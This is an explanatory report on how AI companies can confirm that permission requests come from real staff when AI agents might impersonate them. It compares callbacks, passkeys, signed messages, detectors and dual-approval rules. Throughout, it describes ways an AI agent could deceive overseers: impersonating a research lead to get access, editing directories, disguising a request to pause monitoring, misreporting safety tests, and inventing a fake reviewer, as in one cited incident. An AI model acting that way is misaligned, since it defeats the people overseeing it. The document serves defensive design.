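A personal question tests whether someone knows something that only the real person should know. It worked for the Ferrari executive, whose caller couldn't name a recently recommended book. Such questions work much less well for logins. Google's *New research* (2019) describes a year-long study, with two American universities, of the extra checks Google makes when a login looks suspicious. Questions such as where the user last signed in stopped automated bots but blocked as little as 10 percent of phishing attacks, because a fake page could ask the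 victim the same question. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the current guidelines, forbids services from prompting users for things like the name of their first pet when they choose a password.

An AI agent inside a company may already have read the answer to a security question, so it may not need to trick anyone into revealing it. An engineer checking a research lead's identity would do better to ask about something that happened in person and that nobody wrote down, such as what the two of them discussed at lunch. Such questions become harder to find as companies record and transcribe more meetings, and the real research lead may have forgotten the lunch.

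A code word is a secret that two people agree on in advance, so an impostor can't work it out from facts about their lives. The FBI recommends one for families, but its recommendation doesn't show how often code words stop fraud. A code word's main weakness, like a password's, is that it stays the same, so anyone who hears or reads it once can use it later. An impostor can also ask for it, and a frightened parent might blurt it out. The person who receives the request therefore has to ask for the word and never offer it.

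A printed list of single-use codes would solve the problem of reuse, but an impostor could still talk someone into reading out the next code. At an AI company, staff would also have to keep the word or list out of chat, since some agents read staff messages.

### Calling back on a known number

Calling the lead at the number in the staff directory is a separate-channel check. It works however good the imitation is, because the call goes to the lead's phone rather than the impostor's. An incoming call doesn't provide the same check, even if the lead's name appears on the screen, because the caller chose how to make contact.

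The check fails if someone redirects the number. NIST advises services to look for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change or a move to another phone company, before they send a login code by phone. An agent inside a company might have easier options, such as editing the directory, or answering calls to the lead's office phone if that phone is an app on an account the agent controls. A mobile number that the engineer saved months ago would be safer than a directory listing or an office number.

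The engineer should also describe the request, for example by asking, "Did you want this agent to have write access until Monday?" A lead who is asked only "Did you message me?" might say yes while thinking of a different message.

The evidence for calling back comes mostly from individual cases. The Arup employee discovered the fraud by contacting headquarters, and the manager in the strip-search hoax learned she had been deceived by phoning her boss. Both did so too late, but in each case one conversation was enough. We can't tell from these cases how often a busy person would bother to call. The lead may also not pick up on a Friday evening, so a company that relies on this check has to accept that some experiments will stall until Monday.

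### One-time codes and the Retool breach

A one-time code shows that the person logging in has a particular phone. The service may send the code by text, or an app on the phone may calculate it from a stored secret and the current time. Google found that text codes blocked 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted ones. Some of the targeted attackers charged about $750 to break into an account and often posed as the victim's relatives or colleagues.

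Prompts on the user's phone did better, blocking 99 percent of bulk attacks and 90 percent of targeted ones. But attackers can send prompt after prompt until the annoyed user approves one. NIST no longer accepts a prompt that only asks for approval, and requires the user to transfer a code from one device to the other.

Codes also fail if someone gives them to an attacker. This happened in August 2023 at Retool, which makes a platform for building software. Several employees received texts that seemed to come from the IT team and described an account problem that could affect their healthcare coverage. The company had recently announced a change to its login system, so a message about logins wasn't surprising. One employee followed the link in the text and entered their login details, including a code, on a fake login page.

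The attacker then phoned, posing as a member of the IT team. According to Retool, the caller used a deepfake of that person's voice. The caller was familiar with the office floor plan, some of the employee's colleagues and the company's internal processes. The employee grew more and more suspicious but still read out one more code.

That code let the attacker add a device to the employee's account and keep generating new codes. The employee's Google account also held copies of the codes for other systems, so the attacker could get into Retool's internal network and administration tools. From there, the attacker took over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency industry.

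Retool doesn't explain how it knew the voice was a deepfake, and a caller with an ordinary voice and the same inside knowledge might have succeeded too. The case also shows that suspicion may not be enough, since the employee had doubts but complied anyway.

### Why a passkey resists a false site

A passkey is a phishing-resistant login that uses a cryptographic key stored on a phone, a computer or a small hardware device called a security key. It is safer than a one-time code, which an employee might enter on a false site.

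1. The employee opens a page that looks like the company's login page but has a different web address.
2. The employee types in a password and the current code.
3. The attacker's software immediately enters both on the real site.
4. The code is correct and hasn't expired, so the real site lets the attacker in.

The attack works because nothing ties the code to the page where the employee typed it, whereas a passkey is tied to one site when it is created.

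1. When the employee sets up the passkey, their device creates a pair of linked keys for the real site's address. The site keeps the public key, and the device keeps the private one.
2. At each login, the site sends a random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser gives the device the challenge and the address of the site it is actually connected to.
4. On the real site, the device finds the matching private key and uses it to sign the challenge. The site checks the signature with the public key.
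5. On a false site, the address is different, so the device finds no matching key and signs nothing. The attacker can copy the real site's challenge onto the false page but gets no signature to send back.

A phishing-resistant login fails on a false page even if the page completely fools the employee. Temoshok and colleagues' definition of phishing resistance requires it to work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", here the employee. The employee also has no code to read out over the phone.

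In its 2019 study, Google found that no user who relied only on security keys fell for a targeted phishing attack. People who choose such keys are probably more careful than average, which could explain part of that result. Thubron, in *Google says none of its employees have been phished*, reports that none of Google's more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the company began requiring keys in early 2017. Greater care is a weaker explanation for that result, because the employees had no choice. Both findings are several years old, and Google could count only the takeovers it noticed.

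A passkey doesn't help once an attacker controls the user's computer, as happened to the maintainer of Axios. Some passkeys also sync to a person's other devices through a cloud account, so an attacker who takes over that account could repeat what happened at Retool. For the highest level of security, Temoshok and colleagues require a key that nobody can copy off the device.

### Account recovery and the help desk

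People lose their phones, so every login system needs another way in. When Google tested its extra checks on legitimate users, 38 percent didn't have their phone with them, and another 34 percent couldn't remember their second email address. The paper behind these figures, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), studied 1.2 million legitimate users. The extra checks stopped 52 percent of them from signing in at first, but 97 percent got into their accounts within a short time.

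An attacker who can't defeat a passkey can ask a help desk to replace it. Attackers reportedly did something similar at Marks and Spencer by persuading an outside help desk to reset a password. A stronger login wouldn't have stopped them, because the help desk's job was to restore access for people who couldn't log in.

NIST's rules make recovery harder. For an account that normally needs two forms of proof, Temoshok and colleagues require one of the following:

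- two recovery codes obtained in different ways
- one recovery code and a login method that the person still has
- a repeat of the original identity check.

Some of the most secure accounts belong to people who first proved their identity in a supervised, on-site session. Before restoring access to one of these accounts, the service must compare the person's face or another physical feature with the record from that session. The service must also notify the account's owner of every recovery. However, the guidelines let services add other methods, including a conversation with a support agent, if they analyse the risk and document the method. This could give an impostor a chance to persuade the agent.

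An AI agent inside the company may already know the personal details that a help desk asks for. Notifying the lead that their key has been replaced could still expose the agent, because a lead who didn't request the change will probably raise the alarm. But the notice has to reach a place where the agent can't delete it, so an inbox that the agent manages for the lead would be a poor choice.

A company could avoid most of this by making staff collect replacement keys in person. But someone who lost a key while travelling would then be locked out for days, and the company would have to resist making exceptions for senior people, whom an impostor would most want to impersonate.

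### Signed messages and meeting in person

A digital signature can protect the message itself. The research lead's device uses a private key to calculate a signature from the exact text, and the engineer's device checks it with the matching public key. If anyone changes a word or signs with a different key, the check fails. An agent without the private key can't produce a valid signature, even if it copies the lead's writing style perfectly.

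This protection disappears if the lead's email program signs everything it sends, because messages an agent sends through the program will be signed too. It is much stronger if the lead has to approve each request by pressing a button on a separate device, after reading the request on a screen the agent can't alter. The protection also depends on the engineer refusing unsigned requests, and a missing signature will seem normal if half the company never signs anything.

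Meeting in person defeats voice clones and deepfakes because an AI system can't physically appear as the research lead. It also lets the engineer ask why the agent needs access. But many colleagues work in different cities, so meeting in person is impractical for something as small as a storage request.

Two people who meet in person even once can make their later checks stronger by agreeing on a code word, saving each other's phone numbers and confirming which cryptographic key belongs to whom. KnowBe4 held four video interviews with the fake software engineer it hired. One supervised meeting in person, with a careful look at his identity documents, might have been a better check than all four calls.

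### Can software spot the fake?

Automatic detectors look for traces that AI tools leave in sound or images. They aren't affected by fatigue or by reluctance to doubt a boss, and the best ones are now much better than people at telling whether a clean voice recording is real. But their results vary enormously from one test to another.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. One measure was *AUC*, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Freely available detectors had scored close to 1 on older academic tests, but their scores fell by 45 to 50 percent on the new material, to about the level of guessing.

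The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78 percent of the videos, 89 percent of the audio and 82 percent of the images. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. But people often submitted material because they couldn't judge it themselves, so the test was probably harder than a random sample would be.

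Poor tuning explains some of the free detectors' failures. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the training of a simple free detector and reached 81 percent accuracy, almost level with the best commercial detector on images. Detectors also go out of date, which is a larger problem. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 silent clips of people speaking. Nine detectors published in 2025 and 2026 had AUC scores between 0.44 and 0.70 on these clips, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier set of fakes. Human viewers caught 52.6 percent of the fakes.

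All nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of fakes, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products with newer training data. Retraining seems to help. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe their company's detector, which keeps learning from new fakes. Its AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.936 over successive versions on videos from generators that the oldest version had never encountered.

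A detector with a good AUC can still perform poorly for a company that can tolerate few false alarms. When Miyachi and Uys set their detector to flag only 1 percent of genuine videos, it caught just 24 percent of the fakes in the 2024 collection. If one call in 100 were fake, about a fifth of its alarms would be correct, compared with the 3 percent calculated earlier for human viewers.

The best detection results are for voices. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report that their company's detector made three mistakes on 4,524 short clips, an accuracy of 99.93 percent. The testing company, Podonos, kept the correct answers secret, but Neural Defend ran the detector itself and submitted its predictions. Thirteen of the 28 systems in the October 2026 ranking reached at least 95 percent. But one commercial system flagged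 54 percent of real voices as fake, another missed 31 percent of the fakes, and most of the freely available ones were about as accurate as guessing. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* warns that vendors routinely report about 99 percent accuracy on their own test sets. A company that buys a detector without an independent test could therefore end up with a very bad one.

The winning detector wrongly flagged about 0.1 percent of the real clips. If one call in 10,000 were fake and the detector did as well on calls as on the clips, about one alarm in 11 would be correct, compared with one in 2,900 for the human viewers. That is enough to justify a quick call to the research lead after each alarm. But the clips were clean recordings in English, and Podonos has not yet published results for the versions it altered to sound like phone calls. An impostor may also try to fool the detector.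 *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites studies in which small deliberate changes to an image defeated detectors that otherwise did well.

Detectors that analyse a voice or face don't help with a written permission request. They can also flag a message that the lead approved, if the lead used an AI tool to translate it or read it aloud. Detectors assess how a recording was made, but the engineer needs to know whether the lead wants the agent to have access.

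### Provenance labels

Provenance labels describe where a file came from. One kind is a signed record that a camera or editing program attaches to a photo, video or recording. It can show which device or program made the file and whether anyone has changed it since. Another is a watermark, a hidden signal that some AI companies build into their models' output.

A valid label can be useful evidence, but a missing one means very little. Most genuine recordings have no label, and many apps remove labels when they compress files. An impostor can also choose an AI tool that adds no watermark. An accurate label can still mislead, because if a camera films a fake video on a screen, the label will correctly show that the footage came from a camera.

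Labels are more useful to a newspaper that has a day to examine a video than to an engineer on a live call. They could help with a recorded message from the research lead if the company's devices signed every recording and staff knew to reject unsigned ones.

### When the message comes from the real account

A research lead who is tired of routine messages may let an AI agent answer them from the lead's own account. The company's login system still works as intended, but it shows only which account sent each message, not whether the lead meant what it says. Temoshok and colleagues note that their guidelines protect against the theft of login secrets but not against people willingly sharing them, which few technical controls can prevent.

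The agent might not think of its message as a deception. If the lead told it on Friday morning to keep the experiments running over the weekend, it could take that as permission to ask for write access in the lead's name. The engineer can't tell from the message whether the lead would have agreed to this or been horrified.

The table applies each check to two versions of the permission request. In the first, the agent copies the lead's name, voice or face but can't use the lead's account. In the second, the lead has allowed the agent to handle messages, and it writes from the lead's account.

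| Check | Agent imitates the lead | Agent uses the lead's account |
|---|---|---|
| Personal question | Fails if the agent has read the answer | Fails more often, as the agent can read the lead's messages |
| Code word | Works if nobody has written it down | Works on the same condition |
| Call to a known number | Works if the lead answers | Works if the engineer describes the request |
| One-time code | Helps protect the account, but a false site can capture it | No help |
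| Passkey | Protects the account well | No help, because the lead let the agent in |
| Signed message | Works if the engineer rejects unsigned requests | Works only if the lead approves each signature |
| Meeting in person | Works | Works |
| Deepfake detector | May catch a fake voice or face, but not text | No help with text |
| Provenance label | Little help | No help |

The checks that work in both columns involve contacting the lead directly or using something the lead has kept from the agent. They take the most effort, so an engineer can't use them for every message. A company would have to decide which requests need them, and a change to an agent's permissions is a strong candidate.

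### Separate identities for AI agents

A company can reduce the confusion by giving each agent its own account, with its own login and permissions, so that the agent no longer writes as the research lead. The chat program would add a visible label to each message based on the account that posted it, such as "AI agent working for" followed by the lead's name. The program has to add the label itself because a deceptive agent could leave out one it was supposed to type.

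Separate accounts also make it easier to investigate afterwards. If the agent and the lead share an account, the company's records may show only that "the lead" asked for access at 6:40 on Friday evening, not which of the two made the request.

Labelling AI messages works only if agents can't also use people's accounts. An agent that operates the lead's web browser looks the same as the lead to the chat program, so its messages would have no label. Partial labelling could make things worse, because staff used to seeing labels on AI messages may assume that a message without one came from a person.

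A label also can't show whether an agent is telling the truth. An agent could falsely claim, under its own name, that the lead has approved the change, which is the simplest of the three deceptions described at the beginning. The engineer would at least know that the claim came from an agent, not directly from the lead. But engineers may soon stop reading the labels if agents write most of the messages they receive.

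Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* that criminals have also posed as AI agents to get into companies' systems. An engineer therefore can't rely on a familiar agent's name alone any more than on a familiar colleague's, and the company needs to tie both to keys.

Standards for identifying AI agents are at an early stage. In February, NIST published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, that proposes a project on the subject (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, NIST asks companies and government bodies how organisations should identify agents and control what they can do (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference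 session that NIST gave in November (Galluzzo, 2026).

A company can stop treating messages as permission before any standard exists. It could require the research lead to open the access system, log in with a passkey and approve the exact change there, using an account that no agent can use. The engineer could then ignore any claim about what the lead said, whoever made it. The agent would have to persuade the lead to approve the change instead, which it could do without impersonating anyone.

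## Can approval rules protect a lab when one person has been deceived?

Approval rules can stop a forged request after it has fooled one person, but only if someone else judges the request without relying on that person or on the same forgery. This independence is hard to arrange. Hospitals often have two nurses check the same dose of medicine, but the second nurse rarely works independently, and researchers have struggled to show that the extra check prevents errors. Limits on what any single approval can grant are probably more dependable, because they still hold when everyone believes the forged request.

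### Four rules

Companies had ways to keep one mistake from doing serious harm long before AI. Four of them apply to the permission request:

- *Dual approval* would mean that the engineer could not widen the agent's access until a colleague had agreed.
- *Separation of duties* divides a task among people with different jobs, so that nobody can complete it alone. Whoever asks for the access can't also grant it, and whoever grants it can't edit the record of the change.
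- A *waiting period* delays an approved action for a fixed time, so that other people can find out about it and cancel it.
- A *limit on each approval* caps what one decision can grant. The engineer could open one folder for three days, but not the whole cluster indefinitely.

Dual approval and separation of duties both bring in more people, but two engineers from the same team may know the same things and make the same mistake. A security reviewer who has never heard of the failed job won't be reassured when the message mentions it.

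A waiting period helps only if someone who can tell the request is forged learns of it in time. Suppose the access system notifies the research lead of every request made in their name and holds each change for 24 hours. If the lead reads 90 percent of these notices within a day, they can cancel 90 percent of the forged requests, even if the engineer believed them all. Without the notices, the agent gets its access a day later. A fixed delay also makes claims of urgency less useful to an impostor, because the engineer cannot skip it.

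Limits have to apply to the total as well as to each approval. The Arup employee made 15 transfers. A lower cap on each one might only have led the fraudsters to ask for more transfers, but a cap on the daily total would have reduced the loss. An AI agent could likewise collect small permissions from several engineers, none of whom would see how much access it had gained overall.

### How much does a second approver help?

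Suppose a forged message fools each of two approvers with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, it fools both with probability *p*². If the second approver always accepts the first one's decision, the probability stays at *p*, so the second approval adds no protection.

Most real pairs probably fall in between. If the second approver follows the first in a share *s* of cases and judges independently in the rest, the chance that both approve a forged request is *sp* + (1 − *s*)*p*². The table uses a made-up *p* of 10 percent.

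| How often the second approver follows the first | Chance that both approve | Approved out of 1,000 forged requests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 10 |
| Half the time | 5.5% | 55 |
| Nine times in ten | 9.1% | 91 |
| Always | 10% | 100 |

The permission request could easily end up near the bottom of the table. An engineer who believes the message might forward it to a colleague and ask for a quick second approval. The colleague then sees the same name, photograph and detail about the failed job, along with a sign that the engineer thinks the request is fine.

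Adding more approvers of this kind hardly helps. A third approver who followed the others nine times in ten would lower the chance from 9.1 to 8.3 percent, while one who judged independently would lower it to 0.9 percent.

Approvers who are kept apart can still make the same mistake. An agent could send each of them a separate forgery, and a good imitation of the research lead will tend to fool both. This is much less likely if they rely on different evidence. One could check the access system for a request the lead made there, while the other calls the lead.

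The agent in the AISI incident invented a reviewer to give a second opinion. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Zain Javed, chief technology officer of the security company Citation Cyber, on how to prevent this. Javed recommends that the second approver be independent of the requester, not someone who "showed up alongside the request". He also suggests treating unrequested support as a reason to slow down.

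### What hospitals have found

Hospitals have tried dual approval on a large scale. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how the doses had been checked then compared them with the patients' records to find errors.

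The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed the check for 93.5 percent of them, but they checked only 36 doses, or 1 percent, independently. For the other 92.5 percent, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose to expect. The researchers call this a *primed* check.

Primed checks made no clear difference to the error rate. The odds of an error were an estimated 11 percent lower than with a single check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Thirty-six doses are far too few to show how well independent checks work.

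Voluntary checks had better results. The hospital didn't require a second check for the remaining 1,577 doses, but nurses did one for about a quarter of them, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. Nurses may have paid more attention because they had a reason to want a second opinion. But the researchers could not assign the checks at random, and nurses who ask for help may be more careful in general.

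Other studies are no more conclusive. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and judged three to be of good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. Across the studies that measured compliance, nurses did the required check for 52 to 97 percent of doses.

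An older study, described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a 29 percent reduction. If two nurses made errors independently and either could stop any error, the *p*² formula would predict about one error in 110,000 doses. Some of the gap must come from errors that no second check could catch, such as those made after the check, but the actual benefit was still far smaller than the formula predicts.

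The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, responded to Koyama and colleagues with an article titled *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, since most of the reviewed studies didn't measure whether the checks were independent.

Nurses' errors are also accidents, whereas an impostor chooses a message to get past the people checking it. This could make a second approver at an AI company less effective than a second nurse. But an approver often has longer to check than the few minutes a nurse has at a bedside, and can wait to reach the research lead by phone.

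### Why does the second checker defer to the first?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow double-checking rules. They describe several ways a second check can become a formality. A checker who already knows the expected answer tends to see it. Each checker may assume that the other is taking responsibility, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. Nurses who do the same check many times a day may start doing it automatically.

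Deference is often reasonable too. If a colleague's last 500 approvals were all correct, the 501st probably is. A second approver who investigates it will almost certainly find nothing wrong and will annoy the people involved. Zhao and colleagues cite interviews in which nurses said they deliberately skipped the check when the risk seemed low and they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy.

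All of this would apply to engineers. The second engineer asked to approve the permission request may be junior to the research lead, the first engineer or both, and would usually be right to assume the request is genuine.

Experiments on bribery give another reason for caution about adding a second person. Economists call dual approval the *four-eyes principle*, and many organisations use it to prevent corruption. But Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that the rule made corruption more common in a laboratory game. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the rule to the people offering bribes. The rule had no effect when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the rule increased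 corruption and one in which it reduced it.

The players in these games knew what they were doing and could profit from it, so the results are weak evidence about people who have been fooled. But the games show that two people don't always restrain each other, and that the outcome can depend on whether they expect to deal with each other again.

### What British banks have done

British banks have tried other rules to protect customers whom a fraudster has already deceived. One is Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a customer enters for a payment with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if the two differ. The check resembles a good second approver because it uses evidence the fraudster's story can't change.

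In *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), the UK's Payment Systems Regulator reported that the checks were associated with fewer scams. It estimated that extending them to about 400 more firms would prevent between £6.5 million and £19 million of fraud a year, at a cost of around £20 million. The regulator thought the fraud estimate was probably too low. Those firms handled only a small share of payments, so the estimate is weak evidence of the whole system's effect.

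The checks now cover more than 99 percent of transfers on Faster Payments, the UK's main instant payment system, and banks make over 2 million of them a day, according to the regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. But the regulator doesn't say how much fraud the checks prevent. In 2022, four payment firms told it that fraudsters were adapting by manipulating customers of the firms that had the checks. Customers can still go ahead after a warning, so the decision remains with the person the fraudster has deceived.

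Since October 2024, banks have also been able to delay a suspicious payment by up to a further 72 hours, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the end of the next business day, and must need the time to contact the customer or someone else. The delay can't be longer than necessary, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). There seems to be no published estimate of how much fraud these delays prevent.

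This kind of delay would not suit an AI company well, because it starts only when someone becomes suspicious. A company would do better to delay certain kinds of change automatically, however genuine the request looks.

The best evidence concerns a different measure, mandatory reimbursement. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21 percent lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. The value fell most at the firms that previously had the highest fraud rates. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and some fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics did not evaluate the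 name checks or the delays.

Firms improved their controls once they had to bear more of the losses from fraud. Customers didn't have to become better at spotting fraud for this to work, and the evaluation found no evidence that changes in their behaviour affected reported fraud. Similarly, an AI company might protect itself better by making the team that runs its access system responsible for forged requests than by blaming the engineer who believed one.

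### Which decisions at an AI company need which rule?

The most detailed public advice for AI companies is about protecting model weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, set out five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights*. At the third level, which covers threats from employees as well as criminals, it recommends these rules:

- Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each full copy of the weights.
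- At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to bypass them.
- Security staff must review sensitive actions first, even if this causes a significant delay.
- No more than 20 people can make copies of the weights.

RAND also suggests limiting how much data can leave the server that holds the weights, a protection that doesn't depend on anybody's judgement. Researchers could run any code they like on the server, but it would send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. Even a thief who needed only a tenth of the data would have to wait more than 28 years. An impostor who had fooled every approver would still have to get around the limit or persuade someone to remove it.

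Two newer documents build on RAND's levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends them to the research ideas behind AI models. The experts consulted for it thought that even the least capable attackers could readily exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) worked with security staff from leading AI companies on *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which gives draft requirements for the highest level, intended to stop the most capable states. The draft requires dual approval for operations on the weights and two authorised people in secure areas at all times.

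Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI as an insider threat, but their draft includes no measures aimed specifically at it. None of these documents tests its rules against an AI that impersonates staff. The table is therefore a judgement about which rules fit each decision, based on how often it comes up and whether the company could undo it.

| Decision | How often, and can the company undo it? | Rules that seem to fit |
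|---|---|---|
| Give an agent temporary access to ordinary storage | Very often; it can withdraw the access but not what the agent has copied | One approver, automatic expiry and a cap on the agent's total access |
| Give an agent internet access, or the power to grant access | Less often; the agent could use it to gain more | Two approvers from different teams and a short waiting period |
| Turn off monitoring | Rarely; it may never learn what happened in the gap | Two approvers, one from security, with monitoring restarting automatically |
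| Release a model | Every few weeks or months; it can withdraw an online service but not weights that people have downloaded | Separation of duties and a meeting of the people responsible |
| Copy or move the weights | Rarely; it can't undo a theft | Several approvers in person, a waiting period and a limit on outgoing data |

The case for slow, in-person approval is strongest for moving the model's weights. This happens rarely enough that a day's delay does little harm, and a mistake could be permanent. The approvers would still need to confirm the destination themselves, because a real colleague could bring a false address that an AI agent had supplied.

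Turning off monitoring needs almost as much care, since anything the agent does afterward could go unseen. An agent might disguise the request as a technical fix by writing to an engineer in a manager's name, saying that a monitor is crashing an important job, and asking for the monitor to be paused for an hour. Restarting monitoring automatically would limit the damage, and alerting the whole security team would give more people a chance to object.

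A release involves many people and weeks of work, so one forged message is unlikely to cause one. The weak point is the information those people rely on. If an agent prepares the summary of the safety tests, it could falsely say that an outside evaluator had no concerns. Separation of duties would help, with evaluators sending their findings straight to the people who decide.

Most access requests should not require a second check. In a study by Westbrook and colleagues, a second check took nurses an average of 6.4 minutes. At that rate, second checks on 500 access requests a week would take engineers at an AI company about 53 hours, more than a full-time job. The second approvers would also see so many harmless requests that they would probably stop reading them.

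A narrow grant that expires on Monday is therefore a better answer to the permission request than a second signature. The company could also let agents work in a confined area without asking permission. Thiergart and colleagues take this approach to research experiments that AI models run. These experiments can use code that humans haven't fully reviewed, but only in restricted environments without direct access to the weights.

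The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limiting outgoing data, which some considered highly effective and others thought would seriously harm legitimate work.

### What about emergencies?

Slow approval could be dangerous if an agent is already doing harm. The US government's standard security rules, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, advise organisations to consider this risk before requiring two approvals for actions that may need an immediate response.

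A company can avoid most of the problem by letting one person stop an agent, withdraw its access or turn on monitoring, but requiring the usual approvals to restore access. A mistaken shutdown might waste a lot of expensive computing time, but the company can restart the job.

An impostor can also invent an emergency. An agent posing as a security manager might tell an engineer to disable a monitor, falsely claiming that attackers had taken it over. The emergency rule should therefore cover only actions that reduce what AI agents can do. An agent could still misuse the rule to shut down a rival agent or a safety experiment, so someone should review each emergency action soon afterwards.

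### Will staff work around the rules?

Some people will skip the second approval, especially when they are busy. Zhao and colleagues found that nurses skipped double-checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. An engineer working on a Friday evening could have the same trouble finding a second approver. If the company lets engineers override the rule in such cases, an impostor will have a strong reason to send requests at those times.

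Software can make dual approval impossible to skip. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can carry out the action alone. This ensures that two people take part, as two nurses nearly always did in Westbrook and colleagues' study, but it can't make the second person think about what they are approving.

A company could encourage independent judgement in other ways. The access system could pick the second approver from a rota, so that neither the engineer nor an agent could choose someone easy to persuade. It could show the second approver the exact change and who logged in to request it, but leave out the chat message and the first approver's opinion. And it could require a call to the research lead before the most serious changes. These ideas follow from the hospital evidence, but nobody seems to have tested them on requests for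 access to AI systems.

Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double-checks mainly in higher-risk situations and giving staff the time and tools to do them. People are more likely to take a second approval seriously if they need one twice a month than if they need one twenty times a day.

### Can an AI be the second approver?

AI models already do much of the reviewing at AI companies, and a model could check every access request within seconds. It would check the 500th as carefully as the first, and it could compare each claim that the research lead had approved something with what the lead had done in the access system. For routine requests, a model is probably a better reviewer than a bored human.

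But an AI reviewer can be fooled too, perhaps by a false claim of approval like the one in the AISI incident. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can write code or other material specifically to mislead AI reviewers, and say today's defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Two AI reviewers may also be less independent than two people. Copies of the same model that read the same request will tend to make the same mistake, so the risk stays close to *p* however many copies the company runs. If the agent making the request is another copy of that model, it may be able to predict what the reviewer will accept. Models from different companies might share fewer mistakes, but nobody has published a measurement of how often the same impersonation would fool both.

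For serious decisions, a company could let an AI reviewer block a request or pass it to a person, but not count the AI as one of the two approvers. A deceived AI reviewer would then do little harm unless the human approvers checked less carefully because it had found nothing wrong. To prevent that, the access system could hide the AI's opinion until both people had recorded their own.
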